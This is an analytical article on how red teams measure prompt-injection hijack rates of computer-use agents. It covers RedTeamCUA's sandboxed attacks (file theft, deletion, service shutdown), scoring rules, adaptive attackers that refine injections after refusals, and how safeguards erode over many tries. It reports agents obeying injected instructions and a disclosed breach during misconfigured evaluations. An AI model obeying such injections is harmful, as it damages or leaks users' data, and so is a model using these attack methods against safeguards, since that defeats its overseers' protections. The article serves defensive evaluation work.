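To measure a hijack rate, a red team needs a computer on which an agent can take harmful actions without hurting anyone, and a rule for deciding which runs count as hijacks. Both choices can change the result by tens of percentage points. RedTeamCUA, which Liao and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2026, reports its results in enough detail to show the effect of several such choices.

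### One computer, three websites and 864 cases

The agent works on a virtual machine, a complete computer simulated in software, which Liao and colleagues adapted from OSWorld. Its browser opens three websites that the researchers host themselves: a forum similar to Reddit, a chat service similar to Slack, and a file store similar to Google Drive. An injection on one of these sites can lead the agent to damage the computer, and the agent can send stolen files out through a site.

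The nine user tasks are split equally among installing software, changing a system setting and setting up a project. In each, the agent has to find instructions on one of the sites and carry them out on the computer. For example, the user tells the agent to ask a colleague in the chat how to make Vim the default text editor, and then to make the change.

The attacker's 24 goals fall into three standard categories of computer security. Five concern confidentiality and involve sending out a file. Fourteen concern integrity, such as deleting, altering or locking a file. Five concern availability, such as stopping a service or filling the disk. Each pairing of task and goal has four variants, because the user's request can be general or specific, and the injection can describe the harmful step in words or give it as a command. With nine tasks, this makes 9 × 24 × 4 = 864 cases.

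Before each run, scripts restore the machine to a saved state, add the files the attacker will target, and put the injection on the site. The files are named like bank statements or contacts lists, but their contents are made up. Resetting the machine prevents one run from affecting the next. If an agent deleted the bank statement and nobody restored it, a program that checks whether the file is missing would record a hijack in the next run too, whatever the agent did.

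The agents' standing instructions help the attacker by including the computer's password and permission to use it for commands that need administrator rights. Some of the attacker's goals, such as deleting a system folder, require those rights, so an agent without the password would probably fail at them.

### Keeping the damage inside the test

When an attack in such a test succeeds, the agent actually deletes the file or sends it out, so the tester has to control what the agent can reach. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that Claude models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. OSWorld gives agents a browser with access to live websites, so Liao and colleagues replaced those sites with copies. They criticise OS-Harm, another benchmark for computer-use agents, for leaving the browser open to live websites.

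Their own machine doesn't seem to be fully sealed off from the internet either. Several user tasks involve downloading a package or copying a public code repository, which normally requires a connection. The planned attacks were safe because the stolen files were fictitious and went only to the copied sites, but an agent that did something unplanned might have reached a real server.

Cao and colleagues allowed more contact with the outside world in VPI-Bench. They ran the computer-use agents in a container, which separates software from the rest of the machine, but ran the browser agents directly on a local computer with a real Google Drive account set up for the test. A stricter design would keep copies of the needed packages inside the test network and block all connections outside it. Telling the agent to stay on the test sites is not enough, because the test checks whether it disobeys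 instructions.

### Five outcomes

A run doesn't always end with the agent obeying or refusing the attacker's instructions. The examples in the table assume the attacker wants the agent to upload a private file and then delete it, as in some VPI-Bench cases.

| Outcome | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt | The agent starts to pursue the attacker's goal | It looks for the file |
| Partial completion | The agent achieves part of the goal | It uploads the file but doesn't delete it |
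| Completion | The agent achieves the whole goal | It uploads and deletes the file |
| Recognition | The agent identifies the injection as suspicious and doesn't act on it | It warns the user and continues with the user's task |
| Interruption | A safeguard, a request for approval or a fault stops the run | A confirmation request appears before the upload |

These outcomes overlap because every completion is also an attempt, and a safeguard can interrupt an attempt that has already begun. An agent that ignores the injection without comment shows none of the five outcomes.

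VPI-Bench counts an attempt only when the agent takes an action that serves the attacker's goal, while RedTeamCUA also counts a stated intention to pursue that goal. RedTeamCUA's rule can give a higher attempt rate for the same runs, so the two benchmarks' rates aren't directly comparable.

Cao and colleagues count partial completion as an attempt but not as a success. In more than half of their cases, the attacker wants both a leak and an unauthorised action. If the attacker wants a file uploaded and the original deleted, and the agent only uploads it, the attacker has the data but the run does not count towards the attack success rate. Testers can avoid this by scoring each part of the goal separately.

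Recognition is also a narrower category than its name suggests. Cao and colleagues looked for it only in runs without an attempt, where they counted any sign of concern, including sending dummy data with a justification. The category therefore excludes agents that voice a suspicion and then obey, as many did in *ScamWorld*.

Interruptions are hard to score because the result often depends on what the user does next. OpenAI's Operator asks for approval before critical actions and has a separate check that pauses the run when it detects an injection. Liao and colleagues count the attack as failed if the injection check pauses the run, or if Operator asks for approval while pursuing the attacker's goal. This assumes that the user reads the message and says no. To represent an inattentive user, they also tested a version in which Operator always gets permission to continue.

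Other papers use "success" for what the table calls an attempt. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025), a paper on training models to resist injections, explains WASP's two rates. The intermediate rate counts runs in which the agent turns to the injected task at any point, and the end-to-end rate counts runs in which it completes that task. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) reports the intermediate rate as its attack success rate, to be cautious. *LivePI* (2026), another benchmark for injections, counts an attack as successful once the agent takes concrete steps towards the attacker's goal, and records separately whether that goal was achieved. A cautious definition is reasonable when testing a defence, but comparing the resulting rate with another paper's completion rate would make the defended agent look worse than it is.

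### Checking the machine or asking a model

A tester can establish what happened by inspecting the machine after the run or by asking a language model to judge the log. Liao and colleagues used the first method for completed attacks, with a script for each case that checks, for example, whether a folder is missing or a service has stopped. The script doesn't interpret the page's text, so the wording of an injection can't change its verdict.

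But the final state doesn't show how the agent got there, a limitation that *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) points out in OSWorld's scoring. If an agent sent a file to the attacker and then deleted the message, the machine might look untouched. To catch this, the tester would also have to record what left the machine during the run.

Scripts can also reject results that a person would accept. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures on ordinary tasks. They judged 15.3% of these verdicts wrong, because the agent had done the task or the task was impossible. OSWorld's scripts had rejected valid solutions in 8 of 57 runs, but they found no errors in the 24 runs from WorkArena, a benchmark of office tasks. In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù and Kazemnejad (2025) also found that rule-based checks tend to understate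 success. This error makes an agent look less capable on ordinary tasks, but in a red-team test it would make the agent look safer, because the script would miss a hijack carried out in an unexpected way. Dong and colleagues sampled only recorded failures, so they couldn't measure how often scripts wrongly report success.

State checks still did better in a direct comparison. *OpenComputer* (2026), a set of desktop tasks with automatic checks, compared both methods with human verdicts on 120 runs. The scripts matched the human verdict on 113 runs and the language model on 95. The model tended to miss small differences on the screen, such as two words typed into one spreadsheet cell instead of two separate cells. But before a round of automatic repairs, the scripts matched human verdicts in 85.2% of cases, not far above the model's 79%, so a script that nobody has compared with human judgements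 may have little advantage over a model.

A state check can't detect an attempt that leaves no trace, so Liao and colleagues used GPT-4o to measure the attempt rate. Unlike a script, a model judge could be misled by the same injection that misled the agent, because its input may include the injection or the agent's repetition of it. Liao and colleagues raise this objection to OS-Harm, which uses a model to judge whether attacks succeeded. The same objection can be made to their own attempt rate, though their judge reads the agent's output rather than the whole page.

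Test designers try to reduce the risk by telling the judge how to treat the log. The prompt in *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* (2026) labels the context as evidence and says it contains no new instructions. Nothing enforces this label, just as nothing enforces the labels on an agent's screenshots. *LivePI* also gives its judge the results of automatic checks and evidence from the environment when available, so the verdict doesn't depend on the agent's account alone.

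In VPI-Bench, Cao and colleagues had three models read each log and judge both attempts and completions by majority vote. On 100 randomly chosen logs that the researchers had labelled by hand, the majority matched those labels in 98% of logs for attempts and 95% for completions. With only 100 logs, the true accuracy could plausibly be from about 93% to 99% for attempts and from 89% to 98% for completions. The three judges, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also among the models under test.

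A judge's accuracy doesn't show whether it misses hijacks or reports ones that didn't happen. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends measuring how often a judge accepts work that is wrong, because high accuracy can hide this. If only 5 of 100 logs contained a hijack, a judge that never reported one would be 95% accurate. Judges can also report too many problems. In *PROBE* (2026), which tests whether agents follow company policies, a language model found violations in 77% of 207 cases, and humans found them in 20%.

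Errors of this kind matter more when hijacks are rare. Let $r$ be the true hijack rate, $s$ the share of hijacks that the judge catches, and $f$ the share of other runs that it wrongly reports as hijacks. Then

$$\text{reported rate} = r\,s + (1-r)\,f.$$

Suppose $s$ is 95% and $f$ is 5%. If half of all runs are hijacks, the errors cancel out and the judge reports 50%. If the true rate is 1%, it reports 5.9%, and most of the hijacks it reports are false positives. This judge would be adequate for the high rates in VPI-Bench but useless for measuring a rate of 0.3%, unless a person reviewed every hijack it reported. Even in VPI-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 1.1% attempt rate on BBC News is 2 of 180 runs, so two wrong verdicts could account for it.

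Human labels aren't always correct either. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert checked 30 runs that *AgentRewardBench*'s annotators had marked as successful and disagreed with 8 of them. The paper also found that its automatic verifier agreed with humans less on how an agent had worked than on the result. Deciding whether an agent made an attempt means judging how it worked, so attempt rates are probably less reliable than completion rates when the same kind of judge measures both.

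### The main results

In their main experiment, Liao and colleagues started each agent on the page containing the injection and allowed it 10 steps. They ran every case three times and counted an attack as successful if it succeeded in any run. The last column of the table is calculated from the published rates, and all the others are percentages of cases.

| Agent | Attempted in at least one run | Completed in at least one run | Completed in all three runs | Average completion rate per run |
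|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.5 | 66.2 | 42.3 | 54.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer use | 64.4 | 42.9 | 21.6 | 32.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer use | 74.4 | 31.2 | 11.8 | 21.0 |
| Operator, all requests approved | 47.8 | 30.9 | 6.0 | 17.7 |
| Operator | 14.1 | 7.6 | 0.1 | 2.9 |

To calculate the last column, let $S_k$ be the share of cases in which at least $k$ of the three runs succeeded. A case with two successful runs is included in $S_1$ and $S_2$ but not in $S_3$, so the average rate per run is

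$$\frac{S_1+S_2+S_3}{3}.$$

Counting an attack as successful if it works in any of the three runs matters most for Operator. Its 7.6% rate corresponds to 63 cases, only one of which succeeded in all three runs, while almost two thirds of the successful attacks on GPT-4o worked every time. The any-run rate is relevant to an attacker who gets three tries at the same user, and the all-runs rate to one who gets a single try.

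Operator's low attack success rate depends heavily on the user. When the user approved every request, the rate rose from 7.6% to 30.9%, and the attempt rate rose from 14.1% to 47.8%. The rise in attempts shows that safeguards can hide how readily a model obeys an attacker, because they can stop it before it visibly starts.

The averages also depend on the mix of attacker goals. GPT-4o's percentages imply that 834 of the 864 cases were scored. The model completed 448 of 486 integrity attacks, 86 of 168 availability attacks and 18 of 180 confidentiality attacks. Integrity goals make up more than half of the benchmark and are often the simplest, since deleting a file can take a single command. If the three groups had equal weight, GPT-4o's attack success rate would be about 51% instead of 66.2%.

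The confidentiality cases show why the attempt rate is useful. GPT-4o tried to send out a file in 157 of the 180 cases and succeeded in 18, all through the chat service. No agent in the main experiment completed a leak through the forum or the file store. Liao and colleagues attribute this to the agents' limited ability, since a leak takes several steps, but they note elsewhere that the 10-step limit left some agents unable to finish the user's task after following an injection. The limit may therefore explain some of the failed leaks. Translation errors could also have caused failures for Operator and the computer-use versions of Claude, because GPT-4o converted their actions into commands that the machine could run.

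The user's request also made a large difference. Attacks on the computer-use version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in 47.5% of cases when the instructions were general and 38.5% when they were more specific. None succeeded when the user asked it only to find the right command and report it without running anything. This is consistent with Cao and colleagues' comparison of replying to e-mails with summarising them.

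### Starting at the injection or at the beginning

Liao and colleagues compared starting the agent on the poisoned page with starting it from the beginning, when it also has to find the page. They used 50 cases and allowed up to 50 steps when the agent started from the beginning. Attacks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in 100% of these cases when it started on the poisoned page and 50% when it started from the beginning. The success rate of attacks on Operator fell from 46% to 10%. When all requests were approved, it fell from 94% to 42%.

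These 50 cases had the highest attack success rates across the agents in the main experiment. They are useful for studying strong attacks, but the 50% can't be compared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 42.9% on the whole benchmark and doesn't estimate how often an average injection would succeed.

Selecting the cases this way also affects the comparison between starting points. If the 100% comes from the same runs that Liao and colleagues used to choose the cases, it is partly due to that selection, and the rate would probably have fallen somewhat in any new test. The number of runs may also differ, since the main experiment counted success in any of three runs, while the results from the beginning list one outcome per case, which suggests a single run.

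Liao and colleagues attribute the drop largely to the agents' limited ability, which shows in failures such as not reaching the right page. They inspected every run from the beginning by hand, and their counts support this explanation better for Claude than for Operator.

| Agent | Never reached the injection | Ignored it | Tried but failed | Stopped by a check | Ended abruptly | Recognised it | Completed the attack |
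|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 4 | 6 | 2 | 33 | 0 | 0 | 5 of 50 |
| Operator, all requests approved | 11 | 16 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 21 of 50 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 | 9 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 30 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 38 of 46 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 25 of 50 |

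Claude 3.7 Sonnet got lost or failed to finish the attack in 22 of the 25 cases without a completed hijack. Operator had 45 cases without a completed hijack. Its checks stopped 33 of them, and it got lost or failed to finish the attack in only 6. When all requests were approved, Operator ignored the injection 16 times, more often than it got lost.

Some of the counts are incomplete. The outcomes listed for Sonnet 4.5 add up to 47 rather than 50, and those for Opus 4.5 add up to only 46. The 38 completed attacks on Opus 4.5 are 83% of the 46 listed cases, or 76% of 50 if the four missing cases were all failures. The abstract on ICLR's website gives end-to-end rates of up to 50% and omits the higher figure for Opus 4.5.

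### Would a better agent be hijacked more fully?

Liao and colleagues argue that a low attack success rate can reflect incompetence rather than resistance, so a more capable agent could be easier to exploit. The results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5 support this. In runs that reached the injection, both models started on the attacker's goal about 90% of the time (32 of 35 runs for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 of 44 for Opus 4.5). But Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the attack in 25 of those runs (71%), and Opus 4.5 in 38 (86%). Opus 4.5 also got lost far less often. It seems to have been about as willing as the older model to obey the injection, but better at reaching it and carrying it out.

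Opus 4.6 doesn't fit this pattern. It recognised the injection as an attack in 25 of 50 cases, while Opus 4.5 recognised only 3. A more capable model can therefore be more resistant, although Opus 4.6 still completed all 25 attacks that it didn't recognise. The two models may also differ in training aimed specifically at injections, so these results don't show that general ability caused the improvement.

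The improvement may be partly specific to these attacks. All of RedTeamCUA's injections follow one general pattern, and a model that has learned to recognise it could still miss an injection written differently, especially if the attacker adapts to the model's responses. Liao and colleagues also chose the 50 cases because they succeeded against older agents, so the set leaves out attacks that work only on newer ones.

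A low attempt rate is more reassuring than a low success rate if the agent reached the injection and no safeguard stopped the run first. RedTeamCUA shows that a tester has to measure both ability and resistance, but it covers too few agents to establish a general relationship between the two.

### Runs without an attack

Before their experiments, Liao and colleagues checked that every agent could complete the user's tasks without an injection. Without this check, an agent that lacks skill can appear to resist attacks. Meta SecAlign 70B, an open model trained to resist injections, completed 32% of the 50 selected attacks, but it also completed only 68% of the ordinary tasks, so some of the attacks may have failed because the model lacked the skill to carry them out.

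The tester should also measure how well the agent does the user's task while under attack. *Heads of Security* (2026), which tests a defence against injections, reports this separately from performance on clean tasks. A gap between the two shows how much an attack disrupts the agent's work, even when it doesn't achieve the attacker's goal. But an agent that finishes the task hasn't necessarily resisted the attack. In the runs from the beginning, Operator and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also finished the user's task whenever an attack succeeded.

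Testers also need harmless pages to measure how often an agent raises a false alarm. Operator's injection check was triggered in 30 of the 50 runs described earlier. Liao and colleagues don't report how often it would be triggered on the same pages with an ordinary comment in place of the attack. The check would be valuable if that almost never happened, but if it happened in about 30 of 50 runs, the check would be useless for telling attacks from normal pages, and users would soon learn to dismiss it.

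The tests of separate injection detectors also lack clean pages. On the 50 selected cases, the best detector identified only 30% of the injected pages, and the tests can't show whether it is usually right when it flags a page or flags 30% of all pages.

This control works better if the tester replaces the injection with a genuine extra step, in the same place and a similar style, because blank or obviously harmless pages would be too easy. Real installation guides often include a step that must come first, and all nine of RedTeamCUA's user tasks require the agent to follow instructions that someone else wrote. The agent has distinguished between the two steps if it follows the genuine one and rejects the harmful one, but rejecting both only makes it less useful. The tester can also run the scripts and the language-model judge on these harmless runs, where every reported hijack is an error,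 and use the error rate as $f$ in the formula above.

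## Fixed attacks, adaptive attackers and the number of tries

VPI-Bench and RedTeamCUA both use a fixed attack set: the researchers wrote the injections in advance and did not revise them when an agent refused. Fixed sets are easy to rerun and make agents easy to compare. Real attackers, however, can change an attack after seeing it fail. A person or program that does this in a test is called an adaptive attacker, and the number of tries allowed per test case is called the attempt budget. The same agent can look nearly immune or badly exposed depending on whether the attacker adapts and how many tries are allowed.

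A "try" can mean running an unchanged injection again, picking another from a prepared collection, or writing a new one after studying the last failure. Testers repeat an unchanged injection because a model can respond differently each time, as Liao and colleagues did with their three runs per case. Only rewriting makes an attacker adaptive, but researchers call all three "attempts" in published results. Trying a hundred injections from a collection is probably a weaker test than making a hundred rewrites.

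### Why a fixed set ages

Once developers know which attacks a test contains, they can train the next model on them or on similar ones. A better score on the same test then doesn't show whether the model has learned to distrust instructions in web pages generally or only to recognise these attacks.

Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, from August 2025, describes a test e-mail that posed as a notice from the user's employer and asked the reader to delete e-mails. Claude deleted them. After Anthropic added new safeguards, Claude identified the message as phishing. On a set of four types of browser-specific attack, which included hidden form fields and instructions in a tab's title, the new safeguards cut the attack success rate from 35.7% to 0%. That is good evidence that the safeguards worked on the attacks they were built for, but it is little evidence about other types of attack.

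Anthropic published browser results for Claude Opus 4.5 from three different tests, which makes it a longer-running example. The rates in the table are percentages of the attacks the model encountered, and the last column is for the safeguards Anthropic introduced in November 2025.

| Attacks used against Opus 4.5 | Without safeguards | With the November 2025 safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Automated attacker, 100 tries per environment (November 2025) | 8.0% | 1.4% |
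| Automated attacker, 10 tries in each of 389 scenarios (February 2026) | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| Newer attacks from professional red-teamers (2026) | 17.6% | 16.7% |

The safeguards prevented more than four fifths of the hijacks in November, but only about one in twenty when the professionals attacked. Anthropic explained at the time that the automated attacker combined techniques already known to work. The safeguards had probably learned to recognise those techniques, and the professionals used others. The different reasoning settings in the last test are unlikely to explain much of the gap, since in February they moved the rate without safeguards only from 5.1% to 6.4%.

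An adaptive attacker can also become outdated if it is a program with a limited range of attacks. In November 2025, Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 on a graphical desktop with Shade, an automated attacker made by the security company Gray Swan. Shade searches for injections that work and improves through training and human advice. When Opus 4.5 used extended thinking, in which a model reasons at length before it acts, none of Shade's 200 tries per scenario succeeded. Gray Swan then supplied a stronger version, which exposed vulnerabilities the first had missed. By February 2026, 28.0% of single tries succeeded against the same model with extended thinking, and the attacker broke 78.6% of scenarios within 200 tries.

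### An attacker that learns from refusals

Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *SIR*, measured how much an attacker gains by adapting. They took 50 cases from RedTeamCUA and had a language model write the injections. After each round, a second step analysed the failed attacks and used the findings to guide the next round. Against Gemini 3.5 Flash, hand-written attacks succeeded in none of the cases. The generated injections succeeded in 8% before any feedback, and in 14%, 20% and 28% after one, two and three rounds of feedback.

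| Model attacked | Hand-written attack | Program without feedback | Program with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16% | 34% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4% | 10% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 8% | 28% |

A tester who used only the hand-written attack would have ranked Gemini 3.5 Flash as the safest of the three and perhaps called it immune. The adaptive program hijacked it 14 times, about as often as Opus 4.8, which was hijacked 12 times. Each result comes from only 50 cases, so Gemini's true hijack rate under the adaptive attack could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 42%.

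In *SIR*, Xiong and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the agent achieves the attacker's goal and also finishes the user's task. They check both with scripts that inspect the machine. RedTeamCUA doesn't require the agent to finish the user's task. Some attacks that *SIR* records as failures could therefore have achieved the attacker's goal but prevented the agent from completing its work.

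The gap between the hand-written attack and the program may overstate the value of adapting. According to *SIR*, the program had up to 10 tries per case, so the comparison is fair only if the hand-written attack had as many. The hand-written attack also seems to have been weak. It succeeded in 16% of cases against Opus 4.6, while RedTeamCUA's own injections had succeeded in half of a set of 50, although the cases and the rule for success may differ.

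More tries could also explain part of the rise from 8% to 28%, since each round gave the program another chance at cases it had failed. Another experiment makes it more likely that the program had learned something. Xiong and colleagues took two strategies it had developed against Opus 4.6 and used each on the other two models without further feedback. The rate on Opus 4.8 rose from 10% to 16% with the first strategy and 14% with the second. On Gemini 3.5 Flash, it rose from 8% to 18% and 12%, respectively. All four rates rose, but only by two to five cases each, so the results are suggestive at best.

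Between rounds, the program could see the agent's screens, its written reasoning, its actions, and whether each attack had worked. An attacker who runs a copy of the agent can see most of this, but one who has only posted a comment on a forum usually learns nothing about why an agent ignored it.

### Anthropic's figures and what each one counts

The hijack rates Anthropic has published since August 2025 aren't directly comparable, despite an apparent fall from 23.6% to zero, because the unit of measurement, the number of attempts allowed and the attacks changed. The 2026 figures in the table are for models using extended thinking.

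| Model and setting | Date | Tries per scenario | What the percentage counts | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude for Chrome | August 2025 | Not stated | Attacks, over 123 test cases | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| Opus 4.5, browser | November 2025 | 100 | Attacks encountered | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | February 2026 | 1 | Tries | 17.8% | 9.7% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | February 2026 | 200 | Scenarios with at least one hijack | 78.6% | 57.1% |
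| Opus 4.8, browser | July 2026 | 10 | Tries | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| Opus 5, browser | July 2026 | 10 | Tries | 3.7% | 0% |
| Opus 5, graphical interface | July 2026 | 200 | Tries | 0.54% | 0.25% |

The February figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, and the July figures come from its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5. A system card describes a model's abilities and risks at release.

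Even for the oldest and simplest of these results, it is unclear what the percentages count. A rate of 23.6% matches 29 of 123 test cases, but no whole number of cases out of 123 gives 11.2%. Anthropic may have run some cases more than once or left some out of the second measurement.

The number of tries matters more. With the same attacker and scenarios, a single try against Opus 4.6 had a 17.8% chance of working, while at least one of 200 tries worked in 78.6% of scenarios. Each of the 200-try rates is a multiple of one fourteenth, which fits the 14 scenarios that Anthropic describes for this test in July, so the attacker broke 11 scenarios without safeguards and 8 with them. One scenario more or fewer changes the rate by 7 percentage points.

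Comparing rows of the table can be misleading even where the unit looks the same. In February, 0.29% of tries succeeded against Opus 4.6 in the browser without safeguards. In July, 31.5% succeeded against its successor, Opus 4.8. Anthropic had replaced the evaluation with stronger attacks, and the July results don't include Opus 4.6, so the roughly hundredfold increase doesn't show that the model got worse. The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 is much better because both faced the same July test, and the fall from 31.5% to 3.7% is far too large to be due to chance.

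The test also affects how models rank. In the July browser test without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 29.7% of tries against Claude Mythos 5 and 0.93% against Claude Sonnet 5. On the graphical interface, the rates were 0.82% for Mythos 5 and 2.25% for Sonnet 5. Professional red-teamers supplied the browser attacks and Shade produced the others, so it is hard to tell whether the interface or the attacker caused the reversal.

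VentureBeat's comparison of Opus 4.6's results on two surfaces has this problem. In a coding environment, the attack success rate was 0% in 200 tries, and VentureBeat wrote that moving "that same attack" to a graphical interface raised it to 78.6%. But Anthropic had introduced the stronger version of Shade only for the graphical interface. Opus 4.5's coding results are identical in the November and February system cards, which suggests that the coding attacker had not changed. The older attacker also had a 0% success rate against Opus 4.6 with extended thinking on the graphical interface. The stronger attacker probably caused most of the difference that VentureBeat attributed to the interface.

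Opus 5's result on the graphical interface may have a similar weakness. For its coding tests, Anthropic trained Shade against earlier models and then used it to attack the new one. For the graphical interface, Anthropic says the attacker was optimised "directly against the test cases", but doesn't specify which model it was trained against. If that was also an older model, some of the improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 could disappear once an attacker had time to adapt to Opus 5.

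### How tries add up

If every try has the same chance $p$ of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

With $p$ at 4.7%, the formula gives 38% after 10 tries and 99% after 100. Gray Swan's first benchmark, Agent Red Teaming, used attacks that had worked on several models in a public contest. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the benchmark's measured attack success rates on Opus 4.5 as 4.7% with one try, 33.6% with 10 and 63.0% with 100. The formula is nearly right for 10 tries but far too high for 100.

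Such a gap usually arises because some scenarios are harder to break than others. Suppose that each try succeeds 7.5% of the time in 63 of every 100 scenarios and never succeeds in the other 37. The average chance per try is still 4.7%, but the attacker has broken 34% of the scenarios after 10 tries and 63% after 100, almost exactly what Gray Swan found. Many later successes come in scenarios that the attacker has already broken, so they don't raise the total. When scenarios differ in difficulty, the share broken is lower than the formula predicts from the average.

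Correlated tries can produce the same pattern. If the attacks in a collection are variations on a few ideas, a model that recognises one idea will resist all its variations, so later tries add little. We can't tell from three percentages which explanation is right, but the difference matters to anyone relying on the agent. If 37% of scenarios are safe, more tries won't break them, but if the tries were just too similar, someone with a new idea could. An adaptive attacker might even succeed more often than the formula predicts, because it can use early failures to improve later tries.

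These figures are useful for studying how the success rate changes with the number of tries, but they probably don't measure indirect prompt injection alone. Anthropic published one chart for indirect injections and another that also included attacks by the user, and The Decoder's numbers seem to come from the second. After correcting grading errors, Anthropic reported a success rate of 16.5% with 100 tries against Opus 4.5 for indirect injections only. The benchmark tested agents that call software tools without using a graphical interface.

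Anthropic's own tests show the same clustering. If every try against Opus 5 in the browser had the same 3.7% chance of success, 10 tries per scenario would have broken about 31% of the scenarios. The attacks actually broke 11 of 129, or 8.5%. For Opus 4.8, the same calculation gives 98%, but the actual share was 63%.

The most extreme case is Opus 5 on the graphical interface without safeguards. Shade made 2,800 tries, 200 in each of 14 scenarios, and a rate of 0.54% means that about 15 succeeded. All of them were in one scenario, where the attacker succeeded in about 7.5% of tries. It failed in all 2,600 tries in the other 13 scenarios. The 0.54% average describes neither situation, and it is more than ten times too low for a user whose work resembles the weak scenario.

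### Safeguards against a patient attacker

How much a safeguard seems to help also depends on the number of tries. For Opus 4.6 on the graphical interface, safeguards cut the success rate of a single try by almost half, from 17.8% to 9.7%. With 200 tries, they cut the share of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded by only about a quarter, from 78.6% to 57.1%.

The formula explains why. A safeguard that blocks half of all successful tries at random roughly doubles the number of tries an attacker needs. This is valuable against someone who gets one or two tries, but an attacker with 200 has enough to make up for it. To stop a patient attacker, a safeguard has to make some scenarios impossible to break, or detect the repeated tries and cut the attacker off.

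The July result for Opus 4.8 was even clearer. On the graphical interface with extended thinking, detectors that scan content before the model acts on it reduced successful tries from 7.1% to 5.1%. But with 200 tries at each scenario, the attacker succeeded in 8 of the 14 scenarios with the detectors on and 7 with them off. The extra scenario is probably due to chance, since detectors are unlikely to make the agent easier to hijack, but there is no sign that they protected any scenario against that many tries.

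Safeguards also raise false alarms, which developers can trade against missed attacks. In February, Anthropic replaced its browser safeguards with a version that raised 15 times fewer false alarms in actual use. On Opus 4.6 without extended thinking, attackers broke three of the 389 scenarios (0.77%) with the new version and one (0.26%) with the old one. That difference is too small to show that the new version was weaker, though the percentages alone could make it look three times as risky.

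Which number of tries best matches real attacks is debatable. Anthropic calls its tests deliberately permissive because the attacker can optimise against the exact scenario and try many times. It argues that real attackers usually don't know the victim's setup and risk detection with each try. This is a good reason not to treat 78.6% as a forecast. But an attacker can practise on a separate copy of the agent and, perhaps after 200 tries, send the victim only the version that worked.

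Neither the one-try rate nor the 200-try rate measures that situation. To measure it, a tester would have to rerun each successful injection several times, including in slightly different scenarios, because the attacker's copy would rarely match the victim's computer exactly. The reruns would show which injections had found a real weakness, since those that worked once in 200 tries by luck would usually fail when repeated.

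### The newer Gray Swan benchmark

Claude models eventually did so well on Agent Red Teaming that it no longer distinguished one release from the next, and Anthropic stopped reporting it. Its replacement is the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, which Gray Swan built with Anthropic, other model developers, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI models. Contest participants looked for attacks in 28 scenarios, with goals such as stealing private data, destroying files or making payments. The benchmark keeps 1,130 of their attacks, chosen because they worked on several models.

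Against Opus 5, 0.2% of single tries succeeded, and an attacker had a 2.0% chance of success within 15 tries. For Opus 4.8, the figures were 0.5% and 5.5%. The 15-try figures are presumably averages over the different sets of 15 attacks that an attacker might pick. They are not percentages of scenarios broken, because one scenario out of 28 is 3.6%.

The scenarios cover coding, tool use and computer use through a graphical interface, but Anthropic reports one combined rate, so the 0.2% isn't a hijack rate for computer-use agents alone. A model could resist attacks very well in coding and badly on a desktop and still have a low combined rate. Anthropic's 14-scenario Shade test is the closest thing in the same system card to a separate figure for the graphical interface.

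The 0.2% is also based on few successful attacks. If Anthropic ran each of the 1,130 attacks once, about two succeeded, and one more or fewer would change the rate by half. The benchmark is better at separating models whose rates are far apart. Within 15 tries, attacks succeeded 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark and between 20.0% and 43.9% of the time against three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Differences of this size are unlikely to be due to chance alone.

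The comparison between companies isn't perfectly even. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards but tested the others through their public services, which may have had some. This difference would tend to favour the other companies, so it can't explain their worse results. Anthropic also warns that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was a target in the contest that produced the attacks. Attacks that people developed against a model will naturally look strong against it, so Anthropic doesn't treat Gemini's score as comparable.

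The benchmark is a fixed set, so the ageing problem applies to it too. Its 1,130 attacks worked on the models of early 2026, and nobody rewrote them for Opus 5. The low rate shows that Opus 5 resists attacks like those that fooled earlier models, which helps protect against anyone who reuses known techniques. An attacker who studies Opus 5 itself could do better, as the program in *SIR* did with the models it attacked.

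### What OpenAI and Google publish

When the Opus 4.6 system card came out in February 2026, VentureBeat described Anthropic as the only AI developer publishing such numbers. The card separates its results by surface, number of tries and safeguards, which makes most of the calculations above possible. OpenAI's early report on Operator didn't give enough detail to calculate a rate.

In December 2025, when OpenAI described its work to harden the Atlas browser, it admitted that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Atlas could still have a very low attack success rate on any particular test, because the admission covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet. But users can't tell from the admission how Atlas compares with another agent, or whether it is improving.

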